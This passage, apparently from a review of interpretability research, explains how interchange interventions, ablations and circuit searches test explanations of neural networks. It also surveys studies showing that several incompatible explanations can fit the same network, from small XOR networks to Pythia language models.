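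A third option is to count only the simplest actions that achieve the intended setting, but this requires a definition of simplicity. Suppose a person can go to any of six positions in a row, with a reward at odd-numbered positions and a penalty at even-numbered ones. A model based on random choices predicts that going left, to positions 1 to 3, brings a reward two times out of three. The model is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick one of those three positions at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2 and gets the penalty.

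The circularity is a defect in the definition, and ordinary experiments can avoid it. If a trial protocol specifies the diet in advance, no one can reclassify it after seeing the results. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that protocols and scientific conventions often play this role. Their objection is stronger against summary variables that an algorithm has extracted from data, because no convention defines what it means to set them.

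They also object that theories of abstraction only postpone the question. If a diet counts as an intervention on total cholesterol because it intervenes on LDL, we still have to decide what counts as intervening on LDL, and a more detailed model would raise the same question again. They make an exception for artificial neural networks. A network is an implemented causal model, so there is no doubt about what counts as an intervention on a single activation.

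### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Geiger and colleagues, applies this theory to neural networks. The network is the detailed model, and the summary model is an algorithm that a researcher thinks the network implements. An alignment matches each variable in the algorithm to a group of activations. If the algorithm is a correct summary, setting a group of activations should have the same effect on the output as setting the matching variable.

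The researcher may not know which activation values stand for a given value of the variable. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by patching in the activations from another input, and the algorithm predicts the result. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, describe essentially the same procedure. Let H be a group of activations in network N that the researcher has matched to variable V in algorithm A:

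1. Run the network on a base input b, with H patched to H(s), the value it has for a source input s.
2. Run the algorithm on b, with V set to the value it has for s.
3. Check whether the two outputs are the same.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs (b, s) for which

N(b | do(H = H(s))) = A(b | do(V = V(s))).

For example, suppose a network adds three digits x, y and z, and the proposed algorithm first computes V = x + y and then adds z. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (5, 4, 6). The normal outputs are 6 and 15. Copying V from the source run into the base run changes the algorithm's output to (5 + 4) + 3 = 12. The table shows what would happen in four invented networks, all of which add correctly on every input. The accuracy is for base and source digits drawn at random from 0 to 9.

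| What the copied activations hold | Output after copying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, in one neuron | 9 + 3 = 12 | 100% |
| y + z, in one neuron | 1 + 10 = 11 | 6.7% |
| x, in one neuron | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 | 10% |
| x and y, in two neurons | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 100% |

Testing the networks on ordinary sums could never distinguish them, but the interventions show that a neuron holding y + z does not play the role of x + y. The source (2, 7, 1) also has x + y = 9, so the algorithm again predicts 12. With this source, however, y + z is 8 instead of 10, so the network outputs 9 instead of 11. As with total cholesterol, the effect of "setting x + y to 9" on this network depends on which source the value comes from.

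In the last row, the two copied neurons carry all the information the network has about x and y, so copying them has the same result as running the network on (5, 4, 3). Any network that adds correctly would get a perfect score. The score shows that x + y is a consistent summary of the two neurons, but it is not evidence that the network adds x and y before it adds z.

The score also depends on the choice of inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the neuron that holds y + z also gives the predicted answer, 1 + 11 = 12. This happens whenever x − z is the same in both inputs, so a researcher who tested only such pairs would measure 100% accuracy for that neuron.

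*Interpretability at Scale* treats the score as a graded measure of how well the algorithm summarises the network. A score below 100% is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong algorithm would score. If the networks reported only whether the sum is odd or even, the neuron that holds y + z would match the prediction half the time instead of 6.7% of the time. An algorithm can also work for one type of input and fail for another, which an average score doesn't show.

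A network may spread one quantity over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers can then apply an invertible function to the activations, copy only some of the resulting coordinates (such as the position along a single direction) and convert the result back. *Causal Abstraction* calls this a distributed interchange intervention. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a search method based on this idea made interchange interventions practical for large language models.

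A researcher cannot dismiss a failed test the way Sofia dismissed Omar's experiment, because nobody disputes what it means to overwrite an activation. But a low score is evidence only against the algorithm and the alignment together. The researcher can keep the algorithm and try other groups of activations until one scores well, so several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests.

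## Capital cities and two-hop riddles: which value is written into a neuron

Researchers ablate a component of a network, replacing its value with zero, an average or a value from another run, to find out how well the network does without it. Each replacement value has its own effect, and Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the field has not agreed on which one to use.

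### Four interventions on one neuron

Let H be a neuron or a group of neurons, and H(u) its value on prompt u. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. Let m(u) be the margin, meaning the logit of the correct answer minus that of an alternative, and let m(u | do(h)) be the margin when someone sets H to h. Four common interventions then have these estimands:

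- **Zero ablation:** E[m(u) − m(u | do(0))].
- **Mean ablation:** E[m(u) − m(u | do(h̄))], where h̄ is the average of H over a reference set of prompts.
- **Resampling:** E[m(u) − m(u | do(H(u′)))], where u′ is another prompt drawn at random.
- **Source patching:** E[m(u) − m(u | do(H(s(u))))], where s(u) is a prompt that the researcher has chosen to go with u.

Here is an invented example. A neuron equals 4 on prompts whose answer is A and 2 on prompts whose answer is B, and the two kinds are equally common. The logit of A minus the logit of B is H − 3. The margins are:

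| Value written into H | Margin when the answer is A | Margin when the answer is B |
|---|---|---|
| None (H keeps its own value) | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −3 | 3 |
| Mean, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled, 4 or 2 | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Value from a prompt with the other answer | −1 | −1 |

Zero is not a neutral value for this neuron, because it makes the network favour B more strongly than any prompt does. The averages don't show this. Zeroing, mean ablation and resampling all lower the average margin by 1, while source patching lowers it by 2. We can calculate every row from the others only because the output is linear in H. In most networks it isn't, so we can infer little about the effect of one value from a result for another.

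Li and Janson argue that a replacement value can do damage by deleting information about the prompt or by inserting misleading information, as zero does on the A prompts. To reduce the second kind of damage, they search for the constant that harms the network least. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it completes with "Mary". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. If their argument is right, most of the damage the usual methods measured came from the replacement value.

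### Capital cities: a large effect from a nearly constant signal

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied these interventions to small groups of neurons. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 1.7 billion parameters. It follows up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

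In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. Yavuz chose 12 neurons, mainly by how much zeroing them reduced the correct letter's margin over the other, and intervened on them only at the last position of the prompt.

| Intervention | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero in the 12 selected neurons | 27% |
| Zero in 12 random neurons | 0% |
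| Values from capital questions with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from capital questions with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |

Copying in values from questions about other cities has no effect, but a researcher who ran only the first two tests would have a convincing result. The effects of the separate neurons also add up almost exactly, and zeroing the same 12 neurons lowers the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

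The contrast arises because these neurons' activations vary little between questions. Their median magnitude is 2.53, and they typically differ by only 0.12 from their mean on the other questions. Resampling therefore changes them very little, while setting them to zero changes them about twenty times as much. The network depends on these neurons much as it would on a fixed term in its equations. The small differences between questions could in principle carry information about the city, but exchanging them does not affect the answer.

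The neurons may still carry something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format. Resampling from other capital questions can't detect this, because the replacement values come from prompts with the same format. The selection method also favoured such neurons. It ranked neurons partly by activation multiplied by gradient (how fast the margin changes with the activation), so a large constant activation is enough to put a neuron near the top.

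### Riddles: patching in the intermediate answer

The second experiment used two-step riddles. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", one has to find the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, here Simba, the bridge. For each riddle, the source prompt was the first step's question, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the margin was the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the bridge.

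Yavuz wrote 20 riddles. For each model, Yavuz kept only the riddles that the model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 and whose two steps it could also answer separately. Yavuz then chose 12 neurons for each remaining riddle and patched in their values from the source prompt. An answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers the bridge.

| Model | Riddles | Flipped by the 12 neurons | Flipped by random neurons | Median size of the smallest set that flips | Riddles with disjoint sets that flip |
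|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

When the patched models wrote out their answers, 26 of the 32 began with the bridge. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, answered "France" instead of "Paris" when asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands.

Patching appears both to insert "Simba" and to damage "Scar", since it raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. But values from a riddle unrelated to Simba still lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% for values from the matching source. About half of the effect therefore doesn't require the right bridge, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the bridge.

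Yavuz also zeroed neurons in these riddles, which mostly lowered the answer's logit and did less to raise the bridge's. But Yavuz selected a separate group of neurons for zeroing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value written.

The groups of neurons were fairly specific to their riddles. Patching the same neurons in another riddle, with values from that riddle's own first step, lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%. The subsets that had worked best on the original riddle still worked best when it was rephrased.

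### All 4,096 subsets

A group of 12 neurons has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A subset is minimal if it flips the answer but no smaller set contained in it does. On the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest minimal subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. On some other riddles, a single neuron was enough to flip the answer.

In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer, two minimal subsets shared no neurons. Either could produce the flip without the other, so neither was necessary. Yavuz identified these pairs from the margins and did not check them by having the model write out its answer.

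Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. This result is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the data from Qwen3-1.7B, and the confident cases also involve different riddles.

The near-additivity of the effects offers a simple explanation. If two disjoint subsets each lower the margin by more than its full size, and their effects add, together they lower it by more than twice its size, which is harder when the margin is large. The measured combined effect is somewhat smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so disjoint subsets can occur even when the whole group lowers the margin by less than twice its size. Whether a group seems to contain a unique cause may therefore depend on how close the model was to changing its answer. It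 also depends on the choice of 12 neurons, since others in the network might produce the same flip.

### Values that the network never produces

A trained network's functions are defined for every activation value, but training shaped them only through the values that occurred. Even if a patched activation occurred in some run, it can form a new combination with the activations around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the joint values of two neurons in a layer always lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the circle, but copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside it, 1.41r from the centre. They prove that exchanging single coordinates will eventually produce values outside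 the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

Leaving the range is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It can mislead if the new value switches on a part of the network that was inactive before. In another of their examples, a layer has four activations, and one unit in the next layer computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero for all four activations. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now equals 0.5. The network's output changes to A as predicted, but only because of this unit, which no natural input of class A activates. The experiment seems to confirm an account of how the network recognises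 class A, although the network produced this output through a different mechanism.

The side effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same patch leads to class A in one context and to a third class in another, even though the second context alone would not have produced that third class. Grant and colleagues measured departures from the natural range in three common methods applied to real networks, but these measurements don't show that the departures activated unused pathways. They also found that a training penalty on the departures could reduce them without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

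Researchers can check how unusual their patched activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3 and found that patched activations had lengths within 10% of the originals and almost the same direction. Patching at one position in the text restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position restored none. The patched activations were equally close to the originals at both positions, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the difference. The check is not very sensitive, though, because ordinary activations at these positions all point in almost the same direction.

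How far an intervention moves a neuron matters even without an unused pathway. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the indirect effect of one component includes interactions with the states of other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched values, and are negligible where the network is nearly linear between the two. Zeroing the capital-city neurons moves them about twenty times their usual variation, so these interactions can be larger than they are under resampling.

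### When other components compensate

After an ablation, later components compute their values from altered inputs and may make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy.

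In the sentence about Mary and John, three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. This correctly measures the effect of removing the heads, but it is a poor measure of how much they contribute in an ordinary run. To estimate that contribution, a researcher can remove the name movers while holding the backups at their original values, which gives a direct effect in the sense of mediation analysis. When Gong and colleagues did this with the backups their own method identified, the margin fell sharply.

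Testing one component at a time can miss a backup. Suppose component P supplies the answer, and component B supplies it only when P does not. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup like B can be indistinguishable from a useless component when researchers look only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They therefore measure each head's effect with and without the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. This method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network.

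Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups have to switch on. They argue that many of these components already push against the answer in an ordinary run, and that ablation merely relieves them of something to push against. To test this, they varied the strength of the intervention. For a pair of true and false statements x and x′, they describe any value v written into a neuron by a dose,

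λ = 2(c − v) / (H(x′) − H(x)),

where c is the midpoint between H(x) and H(x′). The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 if it takes the value from the other statement. In the invented example with answers A and B, zero is a dose of −3 on the A prompts and 3 on the B prompts. Mean ablation can also be extreme when the two statements produce similar activations, and in their data it reached a magnitude of 5.1.

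If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found an approximately straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

contribution = a + γλ.

A negative γ means that the component's contribution to the correct answer increases as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative in 52. However, the tests covered only one true-or-false task and components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small on the names task also fitted the law, so the others may include true backups.

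Some compensation occurs without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The strength of the correction depends on how much the previous layer wrote, so ablating that layer also removes some of the correction. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so this mechanism doesn't explain its backup heads.

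### Stating the distribution of interventions

Asiaee proposes a way to make such claims precise, called certified interventional fidelity. The researcher specifies a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions and a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is the average score,

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π.

For the capital-city neurons, Π is a single intervention under zero ablation, while under resampling it is a distribution over the values the neurons take on other questions. In source patching, X is a pair of prompts, so the choice of source is part of D. Two studies that make different choices here estimate different quantities, even if both report "the effect of these neurons".

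A network that recognises handwritten digits shows how much the choice matters. Asiaee reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256, keeping those whose activations varied most. The test replaced the values of randomly chosen units with their values from another image, then checked whether the original and reduced networks still predicted the same digit. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the predictions agreed 99% of the time, but at 50% they agreed only 69% of the time. The reduced network is therefore a faithful summary of the original only under mild interventions.

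The contrast is even larger for the name movers. Asiaee corrupted the names in the prompt, then restored three name-mover heads to their values from the original prompt. This recovered 96% of the original margin, but when Gong and colleagues removed the three heads, the margin fell by only 11%. Restoring these heads is almost enough to restore the answer, yet backup heads can largely replace them when they are removed.

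Once the estimand is fixed, statistics can show how accurately a study has measured it. For n independent tests, the observed average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of error of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence thus requires 738 tests. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look conclusive. A version that takes account of how much the scores vary needed 102 tests to establish that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the margin, compared with 1,875 for a simpler version. Researchers may also test suspected failures more often, as long as they weight the results so that the average still refers to Π.

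None of this shows whether Π was the right choice or whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. Asiaee describes the method as solving the problem of estimation, not identification.

Even estimation is uncertain for the riddles. Patching flipped ten of the eleven that Yavuz tested in Qwen3-1.7B. If these were a random sample from a stated population of riddles, the formula would establish only that patching flips at least about half of that population. But Yavuz wrote the riddles by hand and kept those the model could answer, so it is unclear which population they represent.

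## Small networks computing XOR: several explanations that fit the same interventions

A researcher who has a network's weights can compute any precisely stated effect of an intervention, but explaining why the network responds as it does is harder. An explanation in this field usually consists of an algorithm and a statement of which parts of the network carry out its steps. More than one such explanation may fit all the effects measured so far.

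The definition of identifiability carries over if explanations take the place of causal models. An explanation is identifiable under a given criterion if, for any two explanations E₁ and E₂ of the same network,

E₁ and E₂ both meet the criterion implies E₁ = E₂.

As with causal models, one counterexample is enough to refute this. But someone has to decide when two explanations count as the same, and much of the disagreement below depends on that decision.

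Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this test to the usual criteria. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks are small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and check each one.

### Two ways to search

The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections to consider as circuits.

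One strategy is to find where in the network the computation happens before working out which algorithm it follows. A program keeps one set of neurons and connections, deletes everything else and runs what is left as its own network. This circuit is called perfect if it still computes XOR without error. The program then looks for a logic gate to assign to each neuron in the circuit. It picks a threshold, counts activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and checks whether some gate would produce the neuron's 1s and 0s from those of the neurons feeding into it. If several gates fit, the program keeps them all and continues to the next layer with each.

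The other strategy starts with the algorithm. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and have at most three levels. For each formula, the program maps the intermediate results to groups of neurons and tests the mapping with interchange interventions. A mapping is perfect if the network and the formula give the same output after every matching intervention. Two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source, so the test can cover them all. If two mappings both pass, more interventions of this kind could not distinguish them.

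| | Main XOR network | Another XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Gate interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas with a perfect mapping | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect mappings | 159 | 12 |

Neither strategy found a unique location or a unique algorithm. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. They say most of the explanations they found are incompatible by that definition.

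### NAND on the left or NAND on the right

The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the network with 59 circuits. Two of them use the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it. The algorithm computes XOR from a NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, and a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0.

The circuit's first hidden layer has two neurons, left and right. One interpretation puts NAND in the left neuron and NOR in the right, and the other does the reverse. Both can fit because each neuron has three levels of activation. The activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lowest when both are 1, and in between when only one is 1. Counting activations above a low boundary as 1 gives NAND, and counting only those above a high boundary as 1 gives NOR. The low and high boundaries are −0.003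 and 0.321 for the left neuron, and 0.230 and 0.693 for the right.

| Inputs | Activation of both neurons | NAND left, NOR right | NOR left, NAND right | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| One is 1 | Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Under either interpretation, a neuron in the next layer computes "NAND implies NOR" and the output neuron negates it. Every value in the table is consistent with the network's activations, so we can't tell the interpretations apart by running the network normally.

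Patching could. Take a base input in which one value is 1, so that the network outputs 1, and copy in the left neuron's activation from another input:

| Source of the left neuron's value | Output if NAND is on the left | Output if NAND is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both inputs 1 | 0 | 1 |

The predictions are opposite in both rows. The criterion for gate interpretations never asks for this experiment, because it only compares activations from ordinary runs. The algorithm-first search did patch the same network, and its results favour NAND on the right. All 12 perfect mappings put AND, or its negation NAND, in the right neuron, and none puts it in the left. (Those tests used the whole network rather than the isolated circuit.)

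The 12 mappings also disagree less than their number suggests. Two of the four formulas are

NAND and OR, and not (AND or NOR),

which are the same statement with the 0s and 1s of the intermediate results swapped, and they are mapped to the same neurons. The remaining two formulas add a redundant gate. All four therefore say that at least one input is 1 but not both. What the interventions leave open in this network is mainly the location of OR, which could be the left neuron or a third neuron in the same layer.

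Many of the gate interpretations are also similar to each other. In one pair from the list, the output gate is either "not F" or "G and not F", where F and G are the values of the two neurons in the second hidden layer. These gates differ only when F and G are both 0, which no input to the network produces. The total of 114,230 therefore includes many explanations that differ only in situations that never arise without an intervention, so it is a poor measure of how much remains unknown.

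### Larger networks, more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with different random starting weights. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The true number of interpretations is higher, because the program tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. With five neurons per layer there are 40 connections and over a trillion sets of them, too many to test. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one gate interpretation. These figures omit networks for which the search found no explanation.

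A wider network could have had fewer explanations if training had concentrated the computation in a small part of it. Giving a network more gates to compute did reduce the number. In networks with three neurons per layer, both counts fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly beyond four. Méloux and colleagues had expected the decrease, since a network with more tasks has less spare capacity.

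Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of perfect mappings stayed at about 9.9. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the ambiguity does not come from training alone.

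Méloux and colleagues trained a large network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a few layers of three neurons. Because exhaustive search is impossible in a network this large, they searched only the small final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This extends the result to a network with a more realistic input, but the part they searched is no bigger than the XOR networks, and they designed the network to include it.

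### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The mappings above assign whole neurons to the steps of an algorithm. In language models, researchers often use distributed interchange interventions, which transform a layer's activations before patching them. The transformation, called an alignment map, is usually linear and amounts to a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible function.

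Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom the test has no content. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
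5. The network solves the task.

For any algorithm that solves the same task, there is then an alignment map that makes the algorithm an exact summary of the network under interchange interventions. This holds even if the network computes its answers in a completely different way.

The XOR network illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose someone claims a layer computes NAND. Since every input leaves a distinct activation in the layer, the map can rewrite the activation for the input (0, 1) as a pair containing the value of NAND, which is 1, and a code for "(0, 1)". Patching in the value of NAND from the input (1, 1), which is 0, changes the pair to 0 and the code for "(0, 1)". No input produces this pair, so the designer of the map can convert it back into any unused activation. Choosing one that makes the network output 0 matches the algorithm's prediction. The same construction works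 for a variable that the network never computes, because the map contains the answers.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: the identity map, which matches each variable to particular neurons; linear maps; and non-linear maps built from invertible neural networks. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and outputs true if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the early layers encode the equalities. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex map also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

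The second task used sentences in which one person gives something to another, like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from many stages of training. Non-linear maps gave perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though untrained models cannot do the task. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so these results show that the problem also occurs in networks the theorem does not cover.

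It is also narrower because an algorithm that merely copies the first vector and then computes everything else in one step stayed at about 50% accuracy on the equality task, whichever map they used. The theorem implies that a suitable map should exist if its assumptions hold, and further experiments suggest that the one they trained was too small. Maps trained on the language task also failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its answers, which testing on new sentences with familiar names did not.

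If the maps are restricted to linear ones, an algorithm can again fail the test. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance on the task improved. The eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, so its score could not be used to tell what the model had learned.

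Restricting the search to linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, an assumption about how networks encode information. Like a missing arrow in a causal graph, this assumption excludes some possibilities before any data are collected. If the network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences this way. They lean towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment but say they cannot justify this formally. This is partly because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. Restricting the maps also does not make explanations unique, since the 159 perfect mappings in the main XOR network used only groups of neurons, with no rotation or other function applied.

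### Is one explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. An explanation of a network might similarly be good enough if it lets people predict or control the network's behaviour.

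The pragmatic reply works when the remaining explanations agree about everything the user intends to do, and it is most convincing when they agree on every feasible intervention. Predicting the XOR network's ordinary outputs doesn't require knowing whether the left or right neuron computes NAND. But someone who wants to change an output from 1 to 0 by patching the left neuron needs to know, because the two interpretations imply opposite sources for the patch. A single further experiment would settle the matter, but nobody has tested the gate interpretations by intervention, so the pragmatic reply is weakest for them.

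Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since it would mean rejecting a quite different explanation for having one more node. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one candidate. They find stricter causal criteria more promising. Interchange accuracy tests only the neurons that an explanation mentions, so an explanation that puts OR in the left neuron can score perfectly while ignoring the third neuron, even if patching the third neuron also changes the output. A stricter criterion would require evidence that the omitted parts don't matter.

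### Seventy-five circuits for copying words

Different circuits may also be different descriptions of one mechanism, in which case the number of circuits exaggerates the ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a target word from a prompt that contained five unrelated words, the target, ten other words and then the first five again. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a control mixture.

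ACDC, a standard search program, goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes each one whose signal can be replaced with little effect on the output. The researchers ran it three times for each model and each of the five kinds of prompt, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, so a researcher who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

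The circuits' performance suggests that the bands do not rely on separate computations. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three runs, and those achieved nothing by themselves. The connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Exchanging internal states between rare and common words also gave no sign of separate computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search program picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of equivalent circuits.

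A negative result like this is informative only if the method could have detected a difference. To check this, they trained small networks on an artificial task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In six networks that were shown to use different components for the two rules, the same tests found differences in both structure and function.

The circuits are not completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, while circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more connections. The asymmetry did not recur in a second task on subject-verb agreement, which supports their explanation. Their tests treat each attention head as a unit, so they would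 miss specialisation inside a head.

Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those that the search discarded. In this experiment, that practice raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points and made circuits with different connections look alike.

The result does more to narrow down where the computation happens than which algorithm it follows. The 75 circuits come without an interpretation of each component, and even when two circuits produce the same outputs on every kind of prompt, there can still be several explanations of what happens inside them.

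### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to Méloux and colleagues by changing what has to be unique. In their terms, a network is an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes the network, and two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They then ask whether two networks have equivalent interpretations, which one can try to answer without knowing the interpretations themselves.

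They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, assuming this leaves the mechanism unchanged. They then measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should be no closer to its original than to the other network. The score is 1 if the comparison cannot distinguish the networks and 0 if it always can.

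One test of the score used networks for which the right answer was known. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. The test covered six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, with 100 networks built for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 across the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects broad similarity between algorithms.

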